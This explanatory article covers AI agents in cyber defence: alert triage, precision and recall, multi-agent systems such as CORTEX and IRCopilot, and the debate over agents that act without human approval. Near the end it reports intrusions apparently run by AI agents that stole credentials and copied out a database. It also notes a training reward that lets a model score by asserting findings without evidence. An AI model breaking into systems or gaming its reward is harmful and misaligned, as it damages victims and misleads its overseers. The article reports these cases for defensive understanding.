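# AI agents in cyber defence: how teams of language-model agents detect and respond to intrusions, and how they fail

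## What a security operations centre does and where AI agents fit

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and cloud services for attacks and responds when it finds one. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice from a monitoring system that some activity may be hostile. The team then has to decide whether the alert matters, find out what happened and stop any attack. Security teams now hand parts of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as log searches, until it finishes a task.

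It is hard to say how many security teams use AI agents. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The question covered AI of every kind, so these figures don't show how many used agents.

### One alert, from record to recovery

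Suppose a company's payroll software uses a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. At 2 a.m. the account reads the credentials for the company's cloud storage, which it has never done before. The cloud service logs the event with the time, the account and the network address. Entries like this, together with the logs of laptops, servers and firewalls, make up the organisation's telemetry.

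The line goes to a security information and event management system (SIEM). As the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains, a SIEM collects logs from many sources, compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity and applies detection rules to them. One rule here matches any service account that reads a credential for the first time at night, so the SIEM raises an alert. It can only raise alerts from logs it receives. In the Centre's example, an organisation sends in logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage user accounts), so an attack on the other two raises no alert.

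The next step is triage, where an analyst decides whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it for closer study. A junior analyst looks up who owns the account and whether anyone planned a change that night. Perhaps the payroll team moved a backup job to 2 a.m. and told nobody. Analysts call this a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* and found that most of the false alarms they complain of are benign triggers. This matters for automation because the information needed to settle the case may be in a change request or a colleague's memory and not in the alert.

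If nobody can explain the 2 a.m. read, the analyst escalates it, and a more senior analyst investigates what the account did before and after, which machine the request came from and whether the same address touched other accounts. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, warns that a superficial search at this stage can leave the attacker active on other machines indefinitely. The team declares an incident once the evidence meets criteria that the organisation set beforehand.

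The team then moves to containment, which means stopping the intrusion from spreading. Here, that could involve disabling the service account or isolating the server that sent the request, though this would also stop payroll from working. In eradication, the team removes whatever the attacker left behind, such as malware or extra accounts, and closes the way in. In recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, change passwords and check that everything works before putting it back into use.

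An intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois, followed much the same course. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs it from the centre's records. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious, and then used it to scan at least 250 outside machines and make 1,069 attempts to log in to web services. Most of the alerts came from those login attempts, after the break-in had succeeded. Analysts cut the server off, opened a ticket and confirmed the malicious download. The timeline of the case runs to 23 December. The centre's analysts detected about two-thirds of the 227 successful attacks in its records on the day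 they happened, but the investigations afterwards took 53 days on average.

### Why the work strains people

In the same study, the centre's network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, for a security team of nine. Even at the low end, with all nine working every day, each would have had to judge five or six alerts a minute throughout an eight-hour shift. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers.

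Other counts are far lower. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but notes that some reports give figures well over ten thousand and that no standard benchmark exists. Part of the gap probably comes from what people count, since one rule match and one item in an analyst's queue can both be called an alert. The Illinois centre also runs an unusually open network, which accepts connections from anywhere in the world. Even at 4,500 alerts a day, spending ten minutes on each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts without breaks, according to the SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). In Crowley's survey, practitioners named lack of skilled staff more often than any other obstacle, although only 14% chose it.

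Better detection rules help less than one might expect because attacks are rare. Axelsson showed that when attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, an argument that *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) restates. Suppose ten of a million log records are hostile, and a detector catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless records. It raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false.

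At triage, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a missed attack may lead to the loss of the organisation's data. Nobody may notice the miss, because a closed alert may never get a second look, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Escalating every doubtful alert can also cause misses, because analysts tired by too many false alarms overlook real attacks or get to them late. The Australian agency calls this alert fatigue. When attackers broke into the retailer Target, its monitoring tools had raised alerts that the security team did not heed, according to Yang and colleagues.

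### Measuring triage

Suppose a hundred alerts arrive, ten of them from real attacks. An analyst or an agent escalates sixteen, and eight of those are from real attacks.

- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: 8 of 16, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of real attack alerts that get escalated: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of real attack alerts that the triager wrongly dismisses: 2 of 10, or 20%. It is always 100% minus recall.

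Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.62. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor guide. This triager was right 90 times out of 100 (8 attacks escalated, 82 harmless alerts dismissed), but one who dismissed every alert unread would also have been right 90 times.

Precision also depends heavily on how common attacks are in the queue. If the same triager received 100,000 alerts with ten real attacks among them, roughly the Illinois proportion, it would still escalate eight of the ten, so recall would stay at 80%. But at the same error rate on harmless alerts, it would also escalate nearly 8,900 of those, and fewer than one escalated alert in a thousand would be real. Published tests tend to use a much higher proportion of attacks. Tsegai and colleagues, for instance, tested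 agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) came from an attack. Precision measured on such a set will not carry over to a real queue, though recall is more likely to.

None of these measures covers an alert that nobody opens. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) therefore defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which the team makes no decision. Any comparison between agents and people should include this rate, because an attack does the same damage whether its alert was never read or was read and dismissed. Neither human nor automatic triage can find an attack that raised no alert. Yang and colleagues could check 11 successful attacks against the Illinois network alerts, and the alerts missed 4 of them.

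### From playbooks to agents

Security centres automated parts of this work long before language models were good enough to help. The simplest kind of automation is the playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps that staff write in advance. Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. A playbook for the payroll alert might disable any service account that reads a new credential at night and then open a ticket. It would do this within seconds, even if the cause were a rescheduled backup. The Australian agency warns that such systems can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt a service. Since 2020, the Illinois centre has used a narrow form of automatic response, a router that blocks the addresses behind certain alerts without human involvement.

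Other researchers have trained models to imitate analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on agents for triage, describes one such system from 2025 that closes harmless alerts and escalates critical ones. These systems can considerably reduce analysts' workload, but they follow a set procedure and cannot decide to look for a missing fact.

Security operations centres first used language models as assistants that only read and wrote text. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) classes these assistants as the first of five generations and names GPT-3 and GPT-4 as the typical models. Such an assistant can turn the payroll alert into a clear paragraph and list some likely causes. It cannot check the log to see whether the account has done this before, and it may fill gaps in its information with plausible but wrong details, so an analyst has to treat its output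 as advice.

The next step was to connect the model to tools. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) dates the wider shift from static models to systems that take actions to the years from 2020 onward, with methods for interleaving reasoning and tool use arriving by 2023. An investigating agent would query the SIEM for the payroll account's last thirty days, find no earlier read of that credential, look up the network address and find an administrator login from it an hour before. The advantage over a playbook is that each result shapes the next query, but this is also how an investigation can go wrong, because a wrong first guess leads to a poor query whose result seems to confirm the guess. By late 2025 researchers were dividing the work among several agents, as in *CORTEX*, and standard tool interfaces had begun to restrict agents to a fixed list of permitted calls.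 Such a list can keep an agent from deleting a firewall rule, but it can't keep the agent from running a valid query that answers the wrong question.

An agent that changes systems works in the same loop and can use the same model, but it also has tools for actions such as disabling an account or isolating a server. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI systems on five levels of autonomy, from fixed output to continuous planning and learning, and rates the risk higher at each level. The scale is useful, but it mostly measures how freely a system plans, not what it has permission to change. For example, a playbook that cannot plan can still take payroll offline, and an agent that plans every step may have read-only access.

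### Who looks, and when

Organisations that let an agent act have two main ways to keep a person involved. Suppose an agent concludes at 2:03 that someone has stolen the payroll account, but the analyst on call does not see the message until 2:40. Under approval before action, which practitioners call having a human in the loop, the agent proposes disabling the account and waits for the analyst to agree. If the agent is right, the attacker has had 37 more minutes. Under supervision during action, or a human on the loop, the agent disables the account at 2:03 and the analyst can interrupt or reverse the step. If the agent is wrong, payroll has been down for those 37 minutes. Supervision depends on a person being able to undo the action, which is easy for a disabled account but may not be for a wiped machine.

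In official guidance, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and recommend that staff also be able to choose containment steps manually. CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, issued guidance specifically on AI agents on 1 May 2026, together with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CyberScoop, the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

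People in the field disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do before a person has looked, including which alerts it may close and which accounts and machines it may cut off. Automatic action itself is not in dispute, since antivirus software has quarantined files without asking for years. With an agent, however, a model decides at the time which evidence to gather and which action to take. The issue arises even for a triage agent that can only read logs and close alerts. It changes no system, but quite possibly no person will ever see an alert it closes.

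## How detection and response tasks are divided among agents

So far a single agent has handled the payroll alert, from the first log search to the verdict. Many recent designs divide this work among several agents. One looks up the account, another weighs the evidence, and perhaps a third disables the account. The designers hope that each agent will do its narrow task better than one agent would do the whole job, and that people will find the steps easier to check. The agents are often one language model that the software calls several times under different names, so some designs are much less of a team than others.

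### What makes a team

A team of agents can be as simple as three calls to the same model, as in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025). The model, TinyLlama, has about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The first call reads the telemetry and identifies the cause of the incident, the second uses that diagnosis to write repair steps, and the third rates the risk of those steps. Ordinary program code then combines the answers into a brief. None of the calls can look anything up, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the other two build on the mistake.

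These calls differ only in their role, meaning the instructions each one gets. A design can also give each agent a separate context, which is all the text the model can read when it answers. If one agent reads ten thousand log lines and passes on two sentences, the agent that decides has little to read, but it depends entirely on those two sentences. Agents can also have separate permissions. The agent that searches the logs could hold a read-only credential, and only one other agent could be able to disable accounts. This limits the damage when an agent goes wrong, which separate instructions alone do not.

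When the agents disagree, a lead agent, a vote, program code or a person has to settle the matter. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes AutoBnB, an attempt to compare such arrangements in which teams of model-driven players work through a tabletop training game under centralised, decentralised or mixed leadership. AutoBnB's successor, *AutoBnB-RAG* (2025), covers eight arrangements, two of which have the players argue with one another. The game tests how a team reaches a decision, but not whether the team would find the evidence in real logs.

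A single agent can also automate incident response. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes one small model that handles perception, reasoning, planning and action, and simulates possible actions before choosing one. The paper reports recovery times 23% shorter than those of larger, more advanced models, but acknowledges that the simulation can be slow on complex networks.

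### How agents reach security tools

To search a log, a model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context for the next step. Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and security product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes that need by providing a common interface between models and tools. For instance, a small server in front of the SIEM publishes a list of tools and the format of their arguments, and any agent that follows the protocol can call them.

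*CORTEX* gives an example of such a list for triage. One tool returns a user's account record, another returns raw log events, and another runs a prepared report with values the agent supplies. The tools return results in a fixed format and the software logs each exchange, so a reviewer can find the query behind a piece of evidence.

MCP defines the format of a request, while the operator determines what the request is allowed to do by choosing which tools to list and which credentials the server holds. All the agents in CORTEX share one tool library, which includes a tool for writing the status of an incident record. Based on that description, the agents have separate roles and exchange messages but have the same permissions.

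### CORTEX, a team for sorting alerts

Researchers at George Mason University and the security company Fluency Security published CORTEX in October 2025. If an employee's account signs in from Chicago at 9:00 and from Lisbon at 9:40, then creates a user with administrator rights, CORTEX's orchestrator agent starts a case and manages the handovers between agents.

The behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert, a structured record that lists the account, the time, the rules that fired, a risk score and details such as the network address and city. Its only task is to choose among seven prepared workflows: credential changes, new users, unusual cloud logins, impossible travel, unusual file access, unusual logins to online services, and suspicious commands. This alert would go to two of them, impossible travel and new users.

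Each workflow has its own evidence-acquisition agent, which queries the tools and applies a fixed test. In the travel workflow, the agent checks whether the two logins are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for the journey to be feasible. In the new-user workflow, it checks whether the account received elevated privileges. The agents pass their findings to the reasoning and coordination agent, which compares them and gives the verdict. It also writes a report that lists the accounts and addresses involved and suggests follow-up questions.

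The decision rule cautiously escalates the whole alert if any workflow calls for it. Otherwise the reasoning agent files the alert as expected behaviour, a fault in the detection rule, a fault in the data, or undetermined for lack of evidence. The undetermined label is a weak point because it places alerts the agents could not resolve among those that need no action, when a careful analyst might well have escalated them. The behaviour-analysis agent can also only send an alert to an existing workflow, and none of the seven quite fits the payroll account's first read of a credential.

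The researchers tested the team on investigations from working security centres. These came from a collection of several thousand, covering about ten kinds of case, in which pseudonyms replaced names and addresses. They compared the team with a single model that saw only the alert, and with a single agent that had the same tools and limits on calls and turns. The number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, is a rough measure of cost.

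| System | F1 on alerts needing action | False-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Tool calls | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 0 | 28 s |
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 1.3 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 3.1 | 152 s |

If the false-positive rate means the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates, the gain matters in practice. At 4,500 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, the single agent with tools would escalate about 1,120 by mistake and CORTEX about 640. But the researchers define the rate by "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which taken literally describes real attacks that the system dismissed. They also list recall, the share of real attacks caught, among their measures but report only F1 and this rate. Recall is the most important of these measures for triage,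 and F1 doesn't determine it. With an F1 of 0.78, the system could have missed no attacks, or as many as 36% of them if every escalation was correct.

CORTEX did better than the two single-model set-ups, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. CORTEX made more than twice as many tool calls as the single agent, although both had the same allowance, so it may have done better because it looked at more evidence. Its agents also worked from explicit tests such as the 500-mile rule, while the account of the single agents' prompts mentions instructions and worked examples but no such tests. The description of the experiment names OpenAI's software for building agents but not the model used.

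### A team with one trained member

The agents in CORTEX follow written instructions and were not trained for their roles. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) built a team of four agents and trained one of them. The team deals with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic until it fails. The agents work on stored traffic after an attack, so they do not stop it.

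A context-gathering agent collects the alert history, traffic records and network inventory. The triage agent then either asks a question, such as whether a suspicious machine has contacted others, or gives a verdict. A question-answering agent searches the stored traffic and a read-only graph database of alerts, machines and rules. A critique agent checks whether the evidence supports each verdict and can send the case back. All of this goes into one shared conversation.

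The triage agent is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and the other three agents run on a larger model from the same family. Training an investigator is difficult because a data set may record whether an alert was a real attack, but it rarely records whether each question the investigator asked was a good one. Running a whole investigation to judge a single question takes a lot of resources, so Zloof and colleagues used a checklist. To build it, they took 1,536 points from earlier investigations at which the triage agent had to act, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro propose next steps. Another model identified the findings these steps were meant to produce, and three models ranked the findings by importance.

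During training, the small model suggests eight possible next steps at each point, and a separate model marks which findings on a checklist each suggestion aims at. On a list of K findings, the one in place k has the weight (K + 1 − k)², and a suggestion's score is the weight of its matched findings divided by the total. With four findings, the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1. A suggestion that matches the first and third findings scores 20/30, or 0.67, while one that matches the last three scores 14/30, or 0.47. The scheme thus rewards matching the most important finding more than covering most of the list. Training favours suggestions that score above the average of the eight, with small bonuses for correct format and asking a question.

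The software never carries out the suggested steps in training, so the score reflects how useful a question looks, not what it would have found. The score also doesn't reward a correct verdict. The model can earn credit for asserting a finding before it has evidence, a weakness that Zloof and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers trained the agent on a simulated attack from 2000 and tested it on 1,400 alerts from a separate network recorded in 2018, of which 400 belonged to an attack. The trained agent reached an F1 of 0.869. The same model scored 0.236 without the training, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.701 in the same role. Flagging every alert would have scored 0.444. The trained agent wrongly flagged about 49 of the 1,000 harmless alerts, compared with 164 for GPT-5-mini, and missed about 55 of the 400 attack alerts. The researchers calculate that if only one alert in a hundred belonged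 to an attack, roughly 15% of the trained agent's escalations would be real, compared with 4.5% of GPT-5-mini's.

The test attack was a simple flood, perhaps easier than the multi-stage attack in the training data. Zloof and colleagues did not check how much the name of the detection rule alone would have revealed the answer. They did show that the ranking mattered, since F1 fell to 0.810 with equal weights and to 0.749 with the ranking reversed. But they never ran the trained model without its three helpers and do not report how often the critique agent rejected a verdict, so the results support the training method more than they support dividing the work among four agents.

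### A team that plans, acts and reflects

Clearing up a confirmed intrusion takes many more steps than triage and requires agents to remember information for longer. In their survey of June 2026, Xu and colleagues describe IRCopilot, a system for this work whose four agents imitate a human response team. In *IRCopilot* (2025), Lin, Liu and colleagues had a human expert run the commands the system proposed without adding any ideas, a detail the survey omits.

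A Planner keeps a written outline of tasks, called an incident response tree, with the status and result of each. A Generator turns the next task into commands for the target operating system. After the expert runs them, an Analyst reads the output and adds a task for anything that needs following up. A Reflector checks the tree, the Planner's decisions, the commands and the results for errors, and can make the Planner redo the tree. Each agent has its own session, so a long command output does not push the plan out of the Planner's context.

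On 12 practice machines with 130 sub-tasks in total, GPT-4o alone completed 94 sub-tasks, while IRCopilot, a team of agents running on GPT-4o, completed 128. With o1, a stronger model, the single model completed 113 and the team completed 129. The team improved on o1 by less, but o1 alone had missed only 17 sub-tasks.

Lin and colleagues then removed the agents one at a time. The system completed 55 sub-tasks without the Planner and 62 without the Analyst, both well below what GPT-4o completed on its own, so a badly assembled team can do worse than one model. Without the Reflector, the system still completed about 86% as many sub-tasks as the full system. This suggests that the written plan and the reading of results contributed most to the system's performance, and that the reviewing agent added a modest amount.

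The system solved 28 of a wider set of 35 practice machines, according to the published tables. Lin and colleagues counted a machine as solved if at least one of five runs succeeded, reasoning that several practitioners usually work on a real case. The system solved 13 of the 35 on all five runs. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the design would probably solve more machines now, but the gap between the two counts matters for anyone who would run the system only once.

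A system can also check an agent's commands by running them on an emulated copy of the network instead of asking another language model. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), a planner tries out strategies on a simulated copy of the network, and a small language model trained on public incident data turns the chosen strategy into commands, which the system then tests on the emulated copy. The designers report recovery in around 90% of cases across three attack scenarios on a testbed. The planning still starts from a language model's guess at what the attacker is doing, which they name as the main thing to improve.

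### How teams share what they know, and what it costs

A shared conversation, as in the team of Zloof and colleagues, is the simplest way to keep several agents informed, and an analyst can later read the case from top to bottom. But the agents have to reread it. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and a model reads the whole conversation before each step, ten steps require 55,000 tokens of reading. An early mistake also stays visible to every agent, including the one meant to catch it. Zloof and colleagues don't report the full cost per alert, but their evaluation of 1,554 alerts took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, or about 28 seconds per alert.

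CORTEX used nearly six times as many tokens as the single agent with tools and took more than three times as long, although in theory agents that exchange messages should read less because each sees only its own part. Its designers attribute the overhead to the messages and to long tool outputs. At 4,500 alerts a day, it would process about 106 million tokens, and eight copies would have to run around the clock to keep up. The logged queries make each verdict fairly easy to trace. CORTEX also clears its working memory after every alert so that information from one case doesn't leak into another. An agent investigating the payroll account therefore starts with nothing from an earlier case about the same attacker, unless it finds the traces again in the logs.

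A coordinator made of ordinary program code, like the one that joins the three TinyLlama calls, uses no tokens and always runs the steps in the same order. It can't detect a diagnosis that makes no sense, whereas a coordinating model might, but would need more calls. IRCopilot's tree is between a shared conversation and a coordinator, since the agents keep separate histories and one of them maintains a common record that a person can read. On the 12 practice machines, IRCopilot's model time averaged 177 seconds per machine, against 99 for GPT-4o alone, and it cost about 44 cents. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the cost to about $3.60 and more than quadrupled the time, and IRCopilot completed one more sub-task.

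Calling the expensive agent late can reduce these costs. Xu and colleagues describe a phishing detector in which a lightweight agent inspects the web address before a more expensive one analyses a screenshot of the page.

### What products provide

The Microsoft products divide the work by job, with one agent for triage, another for hunting threats and another for detecting attacks that the existing rules miss. Microsoft launched 11 such agents in 2025. According to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, they "continuously learn and adapt" to each customer's environment. However, according to the product documentation, *Security Alert Triage Agent*, the triage agent can adjust to analysts' feedback only on email and collaboration alerts, and only when the feedback is explicit and approved.

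Coverage also lags behind the announcements. Microsoft announced that it had extended its agent's triage to identity and cloud alerts, and its marketplace listing includes both along with phishing. However, its documentation lists triage of emails that users report as phishing or malware as generally available, and triage of cloud alerts as a preview, which customers can try before the full release.

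Microsoft claims "exceptional precision" for its phishing agent, which a customer would have to measure on its own queue. Microsoft also says its analyst agent can cover up to about 100 megabytes of security data per investigation. The traffic database for the single day in Zloof and colleagues' test held about 40 gigabytes, 400 times as much, so on a large network somebody would have to choose which data the agent sees.

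In November 2025 Microsoft began including Security Copilot, the service behind these agents, in its most expensive business subscription, Microsoft 365 E5. The detection agent marks its alerts with "Security Copilot" as their source, so an analyst can tell which ones came from a model, according to Petri's *Microsoft Security Copilot Dynamic Threat Detection Agent Now in Public Preview*. The detection agent is free during the preview, after which Microsoft will charge for the computing it uses. Microsoft says the triage agent resolves false alarms itself and leaves a written explanation and a graph of the evidence for anyone who later opens the case.

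## The case for agents that respond without waiting for approval

Most of the agents described so far sort alerts, explain them or suggest steps to a person. Some security companies, researchers and governments want agents to stop attacks themselves and tell a person afterwards. They reason that attackers now spread through a network faster than a team can wake somebody to approve a response, so a defence that waits will often fail. Aubley (2026) argues in the subtitle of *Autonomous AI Defense* that it is time to take AI "off the leash". Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told Cyber Magazine (2026) that teams without AI agents cannot match the speed of AI-assisted attacks, however skilled they are. However, Lee's own guidance still asks for human approval of high-risk or irreversible actions.

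### An idea from military research

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), Theron, Pihelgas and Panico argued that people could not easily reach isolated military systems or react fast enough to attacks on them. All three worked in a NATO research group. It brought together scientists from 11 countries between 2016 and 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019).

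*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the group's full design. The agent runs on the computers of a single vehicle, ship or drone. Kott and colleagues assume that enemy malware has already got in, that jamming may have cut the radio link, and that nobody on board knows how to fight malware, so the agent has to choose its own response. It may take destructive steps, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it runs and only within rules of engagement. A remote operator can direct it whenever the link works. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may break the computer it is defending, and weigh that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

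An office network usually has a working connection and somebody on call, so the case for autonomy there depends much more on the need to respond quickly. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, makes this argument for civilian systems too. If a criminal takes control of a fast-moving car, he writes, "waiting for a human incident response team will not do". When even the agent has no time to weigh its options, Kott has it fall back on simple rules of the form "if this happens, do that", as in a playbook.

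### How fast attackers spread

The usual evidence is breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes. The 2024 average was 48 minutes, according to IT Security Guru (2026). The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

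The average covers only financially motivated attackers, as CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) notes. It also leaves out intrusions that ended before the attacker moved to another system, because these have no breakout time. CrowdStrike links the fall in breakout time to AI, but its announcement doesn't give separate times for attackers who did and didn't use AI.

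Other companies report similar speeds. Booz Allen, a consultancy, cites ReliaQuest's finding that intruders took 34 minutes on average to reach other machines, and four minutes in the fastest case. It also cites a Palo Alto Networks analysis in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 hours a year earlier. Theft often comes some time after the spread, so a team that is too late to prevent the spread may still prevent the theft, but it can't count on having that time. CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

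The SANS Institute has published a more dramatic figure, that AI-driven attacks run about 47 times as fast as human ones. In *Own AI Securely with SANS*, Lee bases the AI speed on MIT research in which agents chained exploits in seconds to minutes, and on a test in which a product from the security company Horizon3 gained full privileges in about 60 seconds. He bases the human speed on CrowdStrike's 2023 average of 79 minutes from first compromise to spread. Using 60 to 79 minutes as the human benchmark, Lee calculates that AI is 120 to 158 times as fast, halves the result to be cautious and arrives at 47.

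These steps don't produce 47. Dividing 60 to 79 minutes by one minute gives 60 to 79, and so does halving 120 to 158. Lee also compares the time taken to gain privileges in a test with the time people took to move between machines in real break-ins, which is a different task. With CrowdStrike's fastest case from 2023, about seven minutes, the ratio would have been about seven. Hodgert repeats the 47 for SANS in *The Role of AI in Cybersecurity* as a conservative estimate, but Lee chose the number, and the breakout times are better evidence.

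### Adding up the delays

Five delays separate an intrusion from its containment: detection, waiting in the queue, investigation, approval and action. The team stops the spread only if these delays add up to less than the attacker's breakout time.

Many teams have aimed at the 1-10-60 rule, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. The average attacker now spreads in 29 minutes, according to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), which calls the rule obsolete for that reason. The three targets total 71 minutes, but remediation includes cleaning up, and a team can isolate a machine long before it has finished cleaning it. A team that meets the first two targets in 11 minutes has 18 left to get approval and cut the attacker off. That is probably enough if an analyst at a desk can approve the isolation, but it may not be if the team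 has to wake a manager at 2 a.m.

The payroll alert shows how much delay approval can add. Suppose detection takes one minute, and an agent reaches its verdict in 152 seconds, the median time for CORTEX. The analyst on call sees the message after 37 minutes, the figure assumed in the earlier example.

| Delay in minutes | Agent waits for approval | Agent acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
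| Queue | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Approval | 37 | 0 |
| Action | under 1 | under 1 |
| Total | about 41 | about 4 |

If an attacker spreads in 29 minutes, the agent that waits for approval is 12 minutes late, while the agent that acts at once has 25 minutes to spare. If the analyst answered in ten minutes, the waiting agent would need about 14 minutes and would also be in time. Both agents are too late for the attacker who took 27 seconds, because detection alone takes longer. Under these assumptions, removing approval changes the result only when the attacker needs between about 4 and 41 minutes, and a quicker analyst narrows that range. CORTEX's 152 seconds covered a verdict on only one alert, and tracing a whole intrusion would take longer.

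Removing the approval step does not shorten the queue of alerts waiting for review. According to the SANS Institute, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity and did not page anyone on call.

### An intrusion run by an agent

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives a timeline of an intrusion on 10 May 2026. Clark, who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, argues that a language model chose most of the attacker's steps. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser.

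- 18:23:44: the attacker connects to the marimo server, and 30 seconds later starts searching it for stored credentials.
- 19:26:31: the attacker first uses a stolen key on the victim's Amazon cloud account.
- 19:26:52: the attacker requests a login key for another server from the account's store of secrets.
- 19:30:30: the attacker logs in to that server.
- 19:32:23: the last session ends, after copying out the contents of an internal database.

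The times Clark gives span nearly 69 minutes, though he puts the whole attack at under an hour. The stolen credentials went unused for most of those 69 minutes. A team that got an alert from the marimo server would have had about an hour to cancel them, plenty of time for a person to approve the step. A team whose first alert came from the cloud account would have had just under six minutes for all five delays. Nobody in Clark's report tries to stop the attacker, so the case doesn't show how a defended network would have done.

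Clark's evidence that a language model was involved includes a planning note in Chinese among the commands, which translates as "See what else we can do". The attacker also guessed at the database's tables without any sign of which application owned it. Clark concedes that a careful human script could show some of these signs, but says it could not show all of them within the 113 seconds of the final phase. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a second intrusion, on 29 May, and calls it fully automated. In July, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet detected any attack that used a fully autonomous AI system, according to Asokan (2026), in *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*.

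### Too many decisions to approve

Clark thinks agents reduce the effort of an attack more than they expand what attackers can do. He expects more intrusions because criminals who no longer have to write a script for each target can attack more of them. Lee notes that most security operations centres have two to ten full-time analysts, as they did in 2017, but now watch many more systems. CrowdStrike reported in August that investigative leads set off by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. The company doesn't give the underlying numbers or the share of leads that came from hostile agents.

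If a person has to approve every response, responses have to wait for review. CORTEX might wrongly escalate about 640 harmless alerts a day. If an agent proposed a containment step for each one and an analyst spent five minutes on each proposal, the reviews would take 53 hours a day, more than six full shifts. But an agent that acted without approval would needlessly disable accounts or isolate machines about 640 times a day. The number of alerts therefore justifies acting without approval only for agents that are far more accurate than this, or that act on a small number of alerts with strong evidence.

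Supporters can also point to antivirus software and firewalls, which have long acted without waiting for approval. Nobody could approve each connection that a firewall blocks, and organisations tolerate occasional mistakes. Kott notes this too, but stresses that these tools plan little and leave much of the response to people. The precedent supports an agent whose actions are as narrow as a firewall's, such as blocking one address for an hour. It is weaker for an agent that can disable any account, because administrators can read a firewall's rules in advance but cannot predict a model's choices in the same way.

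### The UK's Cyber Shield

The United Kingdom has made agents that respond at machine speed part of a national plan. Security minister Dan Jarvis outlined a national cyber shield in April 2026. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for putting it into operation within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, published more detail on 7 July.

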